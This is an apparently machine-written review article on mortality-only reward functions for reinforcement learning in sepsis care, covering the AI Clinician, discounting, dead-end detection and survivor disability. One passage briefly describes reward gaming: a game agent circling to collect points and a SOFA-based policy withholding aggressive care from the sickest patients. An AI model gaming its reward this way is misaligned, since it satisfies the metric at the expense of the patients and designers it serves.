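# Mortality-only reward functions in reinforcement learning for clinical treatment

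## Sepsis treatment and learning a treatment policy from hospital records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns a rule for making a series of decisions that maximizes a total numerical reward. Researchers have applied it to records from intensive care units, where doctors adjust treatment many times a day, to produce rules that recommend a treatment for each condition a patient may be in. Many of these programs use a mortality-only reward, which depends only on whether, or when, the patient dies. The best known, the AI Clinician of 2018, recommends doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors (drugs that narrow the blood vessels) for patients with sepsis. Critics object that such a program ignores disability and what patients want from treatment, and that it may recommend aggressive care to people who would refuse it. They also object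 that the hospital records make it hard to separate the effects of drugs from doctors' reasons for giving them.

### Sepsis, fluids and vasopressors

Sepsis is life-threatening organ failure brought on by an infection. There are about 49 million cases and 13 million deaths a year, according to the current international guideline, *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026). Sepsis also leaves many survivors with new or worse physical, cognitive and mental health problems. In septic shock, the more dangerous form, the circulation fails.

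Doctors grade the organ failure with the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). It gives 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: lungs, circulation, kidneys, brain, liver and blood clotting. The total runs from 0 to 24, and higher is worse. *Using the SOFA 2.0 score* (Lobo, Roepke and colleagues, 2025) points out that the score was designed to describe organ failure, not to predict death. It nevertheless turned out to track mortality well. A 2025 revision changed several thresholds, but published treatment policies mostly use the original. Vasopressors add points to the circulation part, so the score partly reflects the treatment doctors gave.

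Researchers usually identify sepsis in hospital records with the Sepsis-3 criteria, which require a suspected or documented infection and a rise of at least 2 points in the SOFA score. *Sepsis-3 criteria in AmsterdamUMCdb* implements these criteria in code. Septic shock also requires vasopressors and a blood lactate above 2 mmol/L. Lactate builds up when tissues run short of oxygen, among other causes. Prescott and colleagues treat it as a marker of trouble in the tissues and warn that it does not measure blood flow directly. Epinephrine, a drug used to treat shock, raises lactate by itself.

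In sepsis, the blood vessels widen and leak, blood pressure drops, and the organs receive too little blood. Intravenous fluid refills the vessels and gives the heart more to pump. The guideline suggests at least 30 mL per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or about 2.1 litres for a 70 kg person. Excess fluid can prolong the need for a ventilator, worsen kidney injury and raise the risk of death. In a Zambian trial cited by Prescott and colleagues, patients on an early resuscitation protocol received a median of 3.5 litres in six hours, compared with 2.0 litres under usual care. In-hospital mortality was 48.1% with the protocol and 33% with usual care. Few hospitals there could provide the breathing support patients need to survive fluid overload, so the result does not directly apply to a well-equipped unit.

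Vasopressors raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. Norepinephrine is the first choice. Doctors adjust its dose to hold the mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, near 65 mm Hg, or between 60 and 65 in patients aged 65 or over. Below roughly 60, blood flow to the organs falls along with the pressure. Vasopressors can disturb the heart's rhythm and severely reduce blood flow to the fingers or bowel. One trial compared a target of 80–85 mm Hg with one of 65–70 and found no difference in deaths but more atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, at the higher target. Among patients with long-standing high blood pressure, though, fewer needed dialysis at the higher target.

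How much fluid to give and when to switch to drugs are still open questions. No trial has compared different starting volumes. The figure of 30 mL/kg comes from observational studies, including one of 612 American hospitals in which patients who received about 4.0 litres died less often than those who received about 1.6 or 6.1 litres. European guidance gives the figure as "up to" 30 mL/kg, while the international panel gives it as "at least" 30. For patients whose organs still lack blood after the first 30 mL/kg, four trials with 3,320 patients found the same mortality under generous and sparing fluid strategies (risk ratio 1.00, 95% confidence interval 0.91 to 1.10), and the panel accepts either.

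The panel suggests giving fluid first and adding vasopressors if blood pressure stays low, but it rates the evidence for this as very low certainty. Two small trials found fewer deaths with early norepinephrine, while the larger CLOVERS trial found no difference at 90 days. Five more trials are under way. The panel's members report that they themselves add a second drug, vasopressin, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.3 micrograms per kilogram per minute. They also cite a reinforcement learning model that suggested starting vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.20, whereas the clinicians in its records had waited until 0.37.

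The guideline panel graded most of this advice "conditional," which by its definition means that most patients would want the treatment but a substantial proportion would not.

A major argument for learning from hospital records is that the trial evidence has gaps. Liu, See and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, cite an estimate that randomised trials support only 9% of treatment recommendations in intensive care, and note that many patients are too ill to enter a trial. Of the 21 studies they reviewed, 16 aimed to find better drug doses. However, the records are observational, like the studies behind the 30 mL/kg figure, and the guideline panel rates the evidence for that figure as low in certainty. Adding more records does not by itself overcome the limits of observational data.

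### One patient over three time steps

In this invented example, a 58-year-old woman who weighs 70 kg has pneumonia and survives. A researcher divides her record into four-hour steps. It has only three steps, though a real record may have dozens.

| Time step | State | Action | Reward | Return from this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mean pressure 55 mm Hg, lactate 4.2 mmol/L, SOFA 6 | 2.1 litres of fluid, no vasopressor | 0 | 98.01 |
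| 2 | Mean pressure 60, lactate 3.1, SOFA 6 | 0.5 litres of fluid, low-dose norepinephrine | 0 | 99 |
| 3 | Mean pressure 67, lactate 2.2, SOFA 8 | No extra fluid, norepinephrine continues | +100 | 100 |

The *state* is her recorded condition at the start of a step. Her SOFA score rises at step 3 although she is getting better, because she is now on norepinephrine. Real systems use far more than three numbers, including age, earlier illnesses, and dozens of vital signs and laboratory values. The *action* is the treatment she receives during the step. A *policy* is a rule that says which treatment to give in each state. Liu and colleagues compare it to a clinical protocol. A policy can be a table with one row per state or a neural network that maps the patient's measurements to a treatment.

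A patient's next state depends on her present state, the treatment and, in part, chance. The usual model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the present state contains everything from the past that affects what comes next. It also treats every time step alike. Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) object in *MedGym* that doctors measure and intervene at irregular times, so a model with fixed steps cannot distinguish a dose given over one hour from the same dose given over six. They add that an ordinary policy gives the same advice for two patients with identical recorded states, even if their bodies would respond differently. This qualifies the claim by Liu and colleagues that a policy's advantage over a protocol is its closer fit to the individual, because a policy can fit a patient only as closely as the recorded state allows.

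The *reward function* assigns a number to what happens to the patient. A terminal reward is given at the end of the recorded stay, and intermediate rewards are given at each step before it. The table uses a mortality-only terminal reward, which is +100 if the patient lives, −100 if she dies, and 0 at every earlier step.

The *return* adds up the rewards from a given step onwards, with later ones counting for slightly less:

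$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The return from step *t* is the reward at that step, plus the next reward multiplied by the discount factor γ (gamma), plus the one after that multiplied by γ twice, and so on to the end of the record. With γ at 0.99, the +100 at step 3 gives a return of 100 from step 3, 99 from step 2 and 98.01 from step 1. If she had died at the same point, these returns would have been −100, −99 and −98.01. In a longer stay, the return three days (18 steps) before the end would be about 83 if the patient survived.

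A return belongs to one patient and is known only afterwards. To choose a treatment, the program needs an expectation. The *action value*, written Q, is the total discounted reward to expect after giving one treatment now and following the policy from then on. Action values obey a relation named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}\big(s_{t+1}, \pi(s_{t+1})\big) \;\middle|\; s_t = s,\; a_t = a \,\right]$$

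The value of giving treatment *a* in state *s* under the policy π is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the treatment that π picks in the next state, averaged over the next states the patient might reach.

The equation lets the program work backwards from the outcome. If 80% of patients in the state at step 3 survive under the policy, the value of that state is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100, or 60. If half survive in a worse state, where blood pressure is still low, the value of that state is 0. At step 2, if a little fluid with norepinephrine leads to the better state 75% of the time and to the worse one otherwise, the value of that treatment is 0.99 × (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 0), or about 44.6. If another litre of fluid without norepinephrine leads to the better state only half the time, its value is 29.7. To find the best policy, the program chooses the treatment with the highest value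 in every state, here the one with norepinephrine, and repeats the calculation until the values settle. Q-learning, a widely used method, builds this choice into the equation by replacing the policy's treatment in the next state with the best available one.

The result of that calculation depends on the percentages, which in this field come from what happened to earlier patients. If doctors gave the extra litre mainly to patients who were sicker in some way that the state doesn't include, fluid will look worse than it is. This distortion is known as confounding by indication.

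### Learning without trying anything

Reinforcement learning normally works by trial and error. A program learning the board game Go can lose any number of games before it plays well, but nobody can let a program withhold fluid from a patient in shock to see what happens. In one large trial of older patients with this kind of shock, more than four in ten died within 90 days, whichever blood pressure target their doctors followed.

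Learning here is therefore *offline*, meaning that the program learns from a fixed set of past records and never tries a treatment. Liu and colleagues write of "trial and error", but doctors carried out those trials years earlier. Q-learning can learn from poor decisions as well as good ones, as Roggeveen, el Hassouni and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reinforcement learning for intensive care medicine*, so it suits these records. The doctors need not have followed the policy that the program eventually learns.

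The records do need to contain the treatments that the policy recommends. Where doctors almost never gave a certain dose in a certain state, its estimated value is an extrapolation, and a program that chooses the treatment with the highest estimated value will tend to choose ones whose estimates are too high. An online learner would correct the estimate after trying the dose, but an offline learner has only the existing records. Researchers have responded with methods that hold the policy near past practice. Conservative Q-learning, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues test, keeps the learned actions close to those that the data support. Roggeveen and colleagues, who worked on ventilator settings for Covid-19, allowed their policy to move each setting only one level up or down at a time. These methods also limit how far the policy can depart from what doctors already do.

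### What MIMIC and eICU hold

Much of this research draws on two public American databases. One, MIMIC, comes from a single hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Its third version, MIMIC-III, covers 38,597 adults in intensive care between 2001 and 2012, according to *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*. The current version, MIMIC-IV, covers 364,627 people and 94,458 intensive care stays, according to *M3*, a paper on querying the database in ordinary language. It contains measurements, orders, diagnoses, procedures, treatments and free-text clinical notes, with identifying details removed (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*).

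The eICU database is broader but covers a shorter period. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues built it from a telehealth system that Philips runs for intensive care units across the United States (*The eICU Collaborative Research Database*, 2018). It contains time-stamped vital signs, laboratory results, drug infusions and severity scores from 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients at 208 hospitals in 2014 and 2015, according to *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived Score*.

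These databases contain much more detail about states and actions than about outcomes. MIMIC-III shows whether a patient was alive 90 days after admission, and one blood-sugar policy in the review by Liu and colleagues took its reward from that. *Development and validation of a simple clinical prediction model for post-stroke seizures* describes the outcomes in eICU as in-hospital ones. Neither database records whether survivors can walk, think clearly or live on their own after they go home. Other collections have the same gap. Roggeveen and colleagues, who used a Dutch database, wanted their reward to reflect quality of life but had too little data from after discharge, so they used the length of the stay in intensive care as a proxy.

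Hospitals do record some of their patients' wishes. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* recommend that clinicians discuss goals of care and prognosis with patients or their families, preferably within 72 hours. MIMIC's free-text notes and eICU's care-plan entries can contain traces of these conversations. For example, a note might record that a man would accept a week on a ventilator but not life in a nursing home. A program that reads columns of numbers can't use that note until someone converts it to numerical data. The same would have to be done for thousands of other patients, many of whom have no such note.

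## How survival becomes a reward and what that reward ranks

A program can use the record of whether a patient died even if it can't use a note about the patient's wishes. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) based the AI Clinician's reward entirely on that record. Most later sepsis systems copy parts of the design, including its four-hour time steps.

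### The AI Clinician, step by step

The team trained the program on MIMIC-III and tested it on eRI, a Philips database with more than 3.3 million admissions to American intensive care units between 2003 and 2016. From both, they took adults who met the Sepsis-3 criteria. They excluded patients whose records did not show whether they had died, and patients whose doctors had withdrawn treatment and so were no longer trying to prolong survival. They also excluded 331 of the 459 units in eRI because of poor record-keeping. The final datasets had 17,083 admissions from MIMIC-III and 79,073 from eRI.

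Each MIMIC-III patient's record runs from up to 24 hours before the estimated onset of sepsis to 48 hours after it, divided into at most 18 four-hour steps. Each step holds 48 variables, including the fluids and vasopressors the patient has received. When staff measured a variable several times within a step, the team averaged or summed the values.

No table can have a separate row for every combination of 48 numbers, so the team used k-means clustering, an algorithm that sorts similar records into a chosen number of groups. They chose 750 groups. Each group is a state, and two more states stand for death and discharge. The woman with pneumonia in the invented example would pass through at most three of the 750 states. Finer groups would describe each patient better, but with more than about 1,000 groups, many would contain very few patients.

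An action combines the total volume of intravenous fluid and the highest vasopressor dose given over four hours. Each has five levels, one for no dose and four that each cover a quarter of the doses doctors gave, which makes 25 combinations. The top range starts at 530 mL for fluid and at 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute for vasopressors, with every drug converted to its norepinephrine equivalent. The actions exclude treatment of the infection itself and support for failing lungs or kidneys, because a larger set would have needed far more patients. *medR* (2026), a paper on reward design that draws its sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, still uses the five-by-five grid.

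The team used 80% of the MIMIC-III admissions for training. For every state and action, they counted how often patients moved to each other state in the next step, and turned the counts into probabilities. They discarded transitions that occurred fewer than five times, which limits the policy to treatments that doctors had given fairly often in that state.

At the end of a patient's record, the program receives a reward of +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission to intensive care and −100 if not. The reward at every earlier step is 0. Because each record covers at most three days, the program receives the −100 for a patient who died on day 60 no later than the third day of data. Komorowski and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99, which they say gives late deaths nearly as much weight as early ones.

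The program then finds the policy by policy iteration. It starts with a random treatment in each of the 750 states and repeats the calculation from the invented example until no change of treatment improves the policy. The team repeated the procedure 500 times, each with a different random selection of training patients and so a different set of states. They scored each policy on the remaining 20% of the admissions and kept the one whose estimated value had the highest lower confidence bound.

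The chosen policy recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in eRI were on vasopressors 17% of the time, and would have been on them 30% of the time under the policy. When a doctor's vasopressor dose differed from the recommended one, it was lower in three cases out of four.

On the scale from −100 to +100, the team estimated the value of the policy in eRI at 84.5 and that of the doctors' own treatment at 56.9. Other researchers have criticised the method behind these estimates. The team also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the recommendations and rose as doses moved away in either direction, but confounding by indication could produce this pattern.

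### Why death and not a score

Death is a useful target because hospitals record it for almost everyone and doctors will not disagree about whether a patient has died. The sepsis trials that guide doctors also measure it. The Zambian fluid trial reported deaths in hospital, and CLOVERS reported deaths by day 90. A trial could at least test whether a policy learned from the same outcome improves it.

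A more technical argument is that a program that maximises a number may raise it without doing what its designers wanted. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (Riachi, Mamdani and colleagues, 2021) describes a program meant to win a racing game that instead circled to collect the same points and never finished. Clinical scores can cause a similar problem. Raghu and colleagues (2017) penalised high SOFA scores, and their policy recommended less aggressive treatment for the sickest patients. Those patients had high scores even when doctors treated them aggressively, and the records contained hardly any untreated ones for comparison.

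That example is weaker support for a survival reward than it seems, because the sickest patients also die more often however well their doctors treat them, so a reward based on death can push the policy in the same direction. Survival at a fixed date still has an advantage over a score, which can improve while the patient gets no better. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey of the field, also favours a reward at the end of treatment over step-by-step rewards that designers devise from prior knowledge, because the outcomes that matter appear only at the end.

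With a mortality-only reward, every dose in an 18-step record shares a single outcome. If the patient dies, the reward doesn't show whether the fluid in the first four hours or the norepinephrine on the second day made the difference. The Bellman equation helps by passing values back through states that many patients share, but it still needs enough patients. The AI Clinician's training records contain 2,635 deaths, and its table has 18,750 combinations of state and treatment (750 × 25), so there is about one death for every seven combinations.

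Because of this shortage, *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives a reward at every step for a fall in the patient's predicted risk of death. The survey likewise concedes that a program that ignores short-term signs such as blood pressure may fail to learn important links between a patient's state and the treatment. Riachi and colleagues add that a reward with only two outcomes cannot account for secondary aims, such as a shorter stay or a lower cost.

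### Which deaths count

A mortality reward needs a cutoff, either a date or a place, and researchers have chosen different ones. The choice changes the reward for many patients. In the AI Clinician's MIMIC-III data, 7.4% of patients died in intensive care, 11.3% died in hospital, and 18.9% had died by day 90. If the reward had depended on leaving intensive care alive, about 11 or 12 in every 100 patients would have counted as +100 even though they died by day 90.

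A later cut-off adds noise because it includes more deaths from other causes. One in ten of these patients had cancer, and a death from cancer on day 80 counts against the fluid the patient received in the first three days. The program cannot exclude these deaths.

Komorowski and colleagues defined survival as being alive at 90 days, but they tested the policy on deaths in hospital because eRI does not record survival that long. *ICU-Sepsis* (Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas, 2024) turned the AI Clinician's model into a public test problem for learning algorithms and kept the 90-day definition. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, 2021) followed each patient over a hospital admission and rewarded discharge, so a patient who leaves hospital for a hospice counts as a survivor.

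Some studies use an even narrower boundary, discharge from intensive care. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival* (Nanayakkara, 2022) counted release from the unit as survival and excluded patients who later died in hospital. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) also counted discharge from intensive care as recovery.

*Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2025) gives +100 for survival "at discharge or at end of trajectory", and its patient records stop after at most 80 hours. On that wording, a patient who is alive at hour 80 and dies the next day counts as a survivor. In the paper's evaluation, the doctors' treatment scores 94.09 out of 100, which corresponds to a mortality of about 6%. That is less than a third of the 90-day mortality in the AI Clinician's data.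 The two groups of patients are not identical, but both come from MIMIC-III.

The table also includes *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2025), which uses the simplest version of the reward, and the MedGym benchmark. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds MedGym's reward from SOFA.

| System | Reward | What counts as the outcome | Mortality-only? |
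|---|---|---|---|
| AI Clinician (Komorowski and colleagues) | +100 or −100 at the end | Alive or dead at 90 days; in hospital for the test data | Yes |
| ICU-Sepsis (Choudhary and colleagues) | +1 or 0 at the end | Alive or dead at 90 days | Yes |
| Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, first version | +1 or −1 at the end | Discharge or death during a hospital admission | Yes |
| Liu, Greenstein and colleagues, second version | The same, plus the fall in predicted risk at each step | The same, plus a mortality index | No |
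| Nanayakkara, standard version | +1 or −1 at the end | Release from intensive care or death | Yes |
| Fatemi and colleagues | −1 for death in one calculation, +1 for recovery in another | Discharge from intensive care or death | Yes |
| Sun and Tang | +100 or 0 at the end | Survival at discharge or at the end of the record | Yes |
| *Exploring a Graph-based Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* | +1 or −1 at the end | Survival or death | Yes |
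| *Improving Sepsis Treatment Strategies by Combining Deep and Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* | Fall in the log-odds of death at each step | Predicted mortality | No |
| MedGym (*A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning*) | Continuous reward during treatment | Organ failure, with a penalty for vasopressors | No |

A reward that includes predicted mortality leads to different treatment advice than a reward for discharge alone. Liu, Greenstein and colleagues compared the two using the same patients, states and treatments. Adding their mortality index to the discharge reward lowered the average fluid recommendation from 485 to 419 mL per four hours. The share of doctors' actions that differed from the policy's recommendations also fell, from 69.9% to 64.0%.

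### What the reward ranks without a discount

Suppose first that the discount factor is 1, so that a reward counts the same whenever it comes. Let *p* be the patient's chance of survival after one treatment now and the policy's treatments from then on. With the AI Clinician's rewards, the action value is

$$Q = 100\,p - 100\,(1-p) = 200p - 100$$

In the earlier example, an 80% chance of survival is worth 60 points. Each additional percentage point adds two points, and nothing else affects the score. Two treatments that both give an 80% chance tie at 60, even if one means a week on a ventilator and the other doesn't. The program must then break the tie arbitrarily, for example by choosing the treatment listed first.

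Exact ties are rare in practice because the program estimates *p* from data, and two estimates seldom agree to the last decimal. More often, a tiny difference decides the ranking. A treatment with an estimated survival of 80.1% ranks above one with 80.0%, however much harder it is on the patient and however uncertain the estimates are.

Without discounting, changing the size of the rewards doesn't change how treatments are ranked. If *p* is the probability of survival, a reward of +1 for survival and −1 for death has an expected value of 2*p* − 1, while +1 and 0 has an expected value of *p*, and both increase with *p*. Choudhary and colleagues chose +1 and 0 with no discount so that the value of a policy would be the probability of survival under it.

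In Choudhary and colleagues' benchmark model, the best possible policy achieves 88% survival, and a policy that picks treatments at random achieves 78%. The model replaces any treatment that doctors rarely gave in a state with a random choice among the ones they gave often, so even the random policy uses only common treatments. The difference of ten percentage points is therefore roughly the model's estimate of the benefit of choosing well among common doses. They warn that nobody should use the benchmark to guide treatment.

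### What a discount of 0.99 adds

With a discount factor below 1, the date of the outcome matters as well. If the outcome comes *n* steps from now, whether it is survival or death, the value becomes

$$Q = \gamma^{n}\,(200p - 100)$$

If a patient is certain to die, *p* is 0. If death comes 5 steps from now, the value is −100 × 0.99⁵, or −95.1. If it comes after 18 steps, the value is −83.5. A treatment that postpones an inevitable death by 13 steps, a little over two days, therefore gains 11.6 points. To gain as much without delaying death, a treatment would have to raise the chance of survival by almost six percentage points.

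For a patient who will probably live, the discount instead favors the quicker treatment, sometimes even when that treatment gives a lower chance of survival. A treatment with a 90% chance of survival and an outcome in 5 steps is worth 76.1, while one with a 95% chance and an outcome in 18 steps is worth 75.1. A program that maximizes this value picks the first, and five more patients in every hundred die. For a patient who will probably die, a 5% chance of survival with an outcome in 18 steps scores above a 10% chance with an outcome in 5.

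These examples use large differences in time. One extra four-hour step lowers the value by 1%, which for a patient with a 95% chance of survival is equivalent to lowering that chance by about half a percentage point. Still, a policy makes this trade-off at every step for every patient. Choudhary and colleagues changed the AI Clinician's discount factor from 0.99 to 1 "to prioritize patient survival over treatment speed".

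Under a discount, the numbers chosen for survival and death also stop being interchangeable. With +100 and 0, as in Sun and Tang's system, death is worth 0 whenever it happens, so postponing it gains nothing, but an early discharge still beats a late one. With 0 and −100, a later death would beat an earlier one, and the time of discharge would make no difference. Both are mortality-only rewards, but discounting makes the total under the first also depend on how long survivors stay.

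The discount applies per step, not per hour. Sun and Tang compared steps of one, two, four and eight hours and report a discount factor of 0.99 for learning. At that factor, survival 80 hours away is worth about 90 with eight-hour steps, 82 with four-hour steps and 45 with one-hour steps. Shortening the steps to follow the patient more closely therefore greatly reduces the value of later survival, unless the discount factor changes too. Sun and Tang set the factor to 1 when scoring the finished policies, so they judged the policies by a slightly different ranking from the one used in learning.

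### Where the record stops

Whether postponing death improves the reward depends on when the record ends. In Nanayakkara's data, the record runs until the patient dies or leaves, so each extra step before a death makes the penalty smaller. In the AI Clinician's data, the record stops after 72 hours at the latest. For patients still in the unit at that point, a death on day 4 and a death on day 89 both bring −100 at the same step, while a death on day 91 brings +100.

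The fixed window still leaves some reward for delaying death. Some patients die within the 72 hours, and for them a later death scores better. The AI Clinician's Markov decision process also does not track elapsed time, so a simulated patient can continue past 18 steps. At each step, the probability that the record ends depends on the state and dose. A dose that keeps a dying patient moving between states for longer will therefore still score higher.

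The same arithmetic helps interpret the AI Clinician's main result. In the test hospitals, 16.4% of patients died, which would give the doctors' treatment a value of 67.2 without a discount. If most records ran for the full 18 steps, the reward comes 17 steps after the first, and the discount lowers the value to 56.6, very close to the reported 56.9. On the same basis, a group in which every patient survived would score 84.3, and the reported value of the AI Clinician's policy is 84.5. Taken literally, that estimate means almost nobody would have died of sepsis if doctors had followed the program's doses. This is not believable, which is a reason to distrust the estimate even before looking at how the team made it.

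Nanayakkara objects that discounting makes the values hard for a doctor to interpret, and replaces the fixed discount with the patient's own risk. Let *h* be the chance that the patient dies during the present step, given the state and the treatment. The value of a treatment is then

$$Q_S(s,a) = \big(1-h(s,a)\big)\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{a'} Q_S(s',a')\Big]$$

with 1 for release from intensive care and 0 for death. In words, it is the chance of surviving this step multiplied by the chance of surviving the rest of the stay with the best treatment. If the risks over three steps are 2%, 5% and 1%, the value is 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.99, or about 92%. A longer stay costs only the risk that each extra step carries.

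Nanayakkara compared this with the standard reward of +1 or −1 on 18,472 patients from MIMIC-III, after rescaling both sets of values to between 0 and 1. With the standard reward, the median value for patients in the last 24 hours before death was still above 0.75. The new values clearly separated survivors from non-survivors, which makes them easier to trust. But as Nanayakkara points out, a policy depends only on how the values rank the treatments, so a program with badly scaled values may still choose well.

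The risk *h* is also an estimate. Only 0.07% of the hourly states in the data were deaths, so Nanayakkara trained the model on extra examples from patients who died. This tends to raise predicted risks unless they are corrected afterwards. Risks that are too high would compound over a long stay and act much like the discount they replaced.

### Using death to find treatments to avoid

When every available treatment ends in death, all 25 have a survival probability *p* of 0 and an undiscounted value of −100, so the reward gives no basis for choosing among them. Fatemi and colleagues call such a state a medical dead-end and built a method to identify these states and the treatments that lead to them.

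Offline records seldom show which treatment is best, because doctors rarely tried some of the alternatives. But the records may be enough to show that a treatment is dangerous if patients in similar states who received it usually died. The method therefore warns against dangerous treatments and leaves the choice among the rest to the doctor.

It runs two separate calculations, both without a discount. The first gives −1 for death and 0 for everything else, so the best achievable action value is the negative of the patient's chance of dying after the treatment, given the best possible care from then on. Fatemi and colleagues prove that this chance is the sum of three probabilities: that death follows the treatment at once, that the treatment moves the patient into a dead-end, and that the patient later dies through bad luck despite the best care. If these are 5%, 10% and 5%, the action value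 is −0.20. In a dead-end, every treatment has an action value of exactly −1.

The action value also sets a limit on how often a policy may give the treatment:

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a)$$

Here π(*s*,*a*) is the share of the time that the policy gives treatment *a* in state *s*, and *Q*_D is the action value from the first calculation. The policy may give a treatment with a value of −0.20 up to 80% of the time, and one with a value of −0.95 up to 5% of the time. If a treatment has at least an 80% chance of leading to death or a dead-end, the rule guarantees that the policy gives it at most 20% of the time.

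The second calculation gives +1 for recovery and 0 for everything else, so its best value is the highest remaining chance of recovery. If every stay ends in death or recovery, their chances add up to 1, and in theory one calculation would be enough. In practice, a neural network estimates each chance from limited data and makes errors, so the second calculation serves as a check on the first.

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, of whom 1,881 died, with the usual 25 treatments. They raised a red flag when the estimated chance of death was at least 25% and the estimated chance of recovery was no more than 75%, and a yellow flag at 15% and 85%. They judged each state by the median estimates over the 25 treatments. The team chose these thresholds, which are far from certainty, because they gave the fewest errors, and warns that a red flag does not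 prove that a state is a dead-end.

Among patients held back for testing, the method flagged more than 12% of treatments given to non-survivors 24 hours before death, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. It classified 2.7% of non-survivors as being in a dead-end as early as 48 hours before death. About a third of non-survivors had a red flag that lasted more than eight hours, compared with 0.5% of survivors.

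So the flags do pick out patients who are likely to die, but it is harder to show that the flagged treatments contributed. In 151 patients, Fatemi and colleagues found that the values began to fall four to eight hours before the first flag, just as doctors sharply increased fluids and vasopressors. They suggest that the treatments may have played a part, and note that survivors and non-survivors had similar SOFA scores and values until then. But doctors also increase treatment when they see a patient getting worse, and similar scores don't rule out a difference that the doctors could see and the database did not record. The team lists this entanglement of treatment and outcome as a question for further work, and had not tested the method on a second hospital.

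For patients who did not survive, the method treats the last recorded point as death, although the patient may have lived for hours or days after it. That point can be when staff disconnected the equipment or when the patient asked them to stop treatment. In one of the cases that Fatemi and colleagues present as confirming a dead-end, the clinical notes mention a discussion about moving the patient to "comfort measures only". If many patients in a given state make that decision, the state will look like one in which no treatment could have prevented death.

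## Disability, treatment burden and patients' goals that the reward omits

The AI Clinician's reward function gives the same +100 for a patient who has gone home and returned to work as for one who has moved into a nursing home and no longer recognizes her children, provided both are alive on day 90. Ignoring this difference matters if many survivors are badly off and if the choice of treatment affects how many.

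### What survivors live with

The best-known evidence comes from older Americans. *Long-term Cognitive Impairment and Functional Disability Among Survivors of Severe Sepsis* (Iwashyna, Ely and colleagues, 2010) linked a national study that interviews people over 50 every two years to participants' hospital insurance claims. Because the interviews began before anyone fell ill, the team could compare survivors with their own earlier condition. They analyzed 516 people, average age 77, who survived 623 hospital stays for severe sepsis, an older term for sepsis with organ failure.

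Among sepsis survivors, 6.1% had moderate or severe cognitive impairment, roughly equivalent to dementia, before the illness, and 16.7% had it at the first interview afterwards. The researchers also counted how many of 11 everyday activities, such as walking, dressing and managing money, each person needed help with. People who had needed help with three or fewer before sepsis needed help with about 1.5 more afterwards. A comparison group of patients who were in hospital for other reasons and did not receive intensive care needed help with only about 0.5 more activities and showed no clear change in cognition. The losses after sepsis lasted for up to eight years of follow-up.

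These patients were older than those in the AI Clinician's records, and only 43% of their hospital stays included intensive care. Yende, Austin and colleagues (2016), in *Long-Term Quality of Life Among Survivors of Severe Sepsis*, studied a group closer to the AI Clinician's. They used data from two international drug trials, ACCESS and PROWESS-SHOCK, and included only patients who had lived at home without help before they fell ill. The average age was just over 60, and about a third died within six months.

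Of the 580 ACCESS survivors whose condition the researchers knew at six months, 58% were at home and fully functional. Another 23% were at home but needed help, and 10% were in a nursing home, a rehabilitation facility or a hospital. The researchers did not know where the rest were living. Walking was a problem for 37.5% and usual activities for 44%. Of the 218 people with walking problems, 45 had none at one year, 105 still had them, 15 had died, and the researchers had no information on the other 53. Both trials had excluded patients who did not want aggressive care, so these are outcomes among people who had accepted it.

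In a recent Japanese cohort, sepsis outcomes differed greatly between discharge and a year later. In *One-year outcomes in sepsis*, Liu, Watanabe and colleagues (2025) followed 339 patients from 21 intensive care units, all of whom could walk before they fell ill. In hospital, 23% died, and by 12 months after discharge 37% had died. Among those who left hospital alive, 85% had a physical, cognitive or mental health impairment at discharge. A year later, 45% of the survivors the researchers reached still had one. Of 62 people who had previously held a job, 27 were working. The study enrolled only about a quarter of the sepsis patients in these units, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere. Still, systems that reward discharge give their full +1 when most survivors are impaired and nobody can yet tell which of them will recover.

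Fleischmann-Struzek, Born and colleagues (2024), in *Functional dependence following intensive care unit-treated sepsis*, followed 753 German survivors of intensive care. They estimate that after three years about 25% still depended on others, 30% had regained their independence and 45% had died. The review *Sepsis-associated encephalopathy* cites a study of 116,507 German survivors, in which 31.5% of those who had not previously needed nursing care came to need it.

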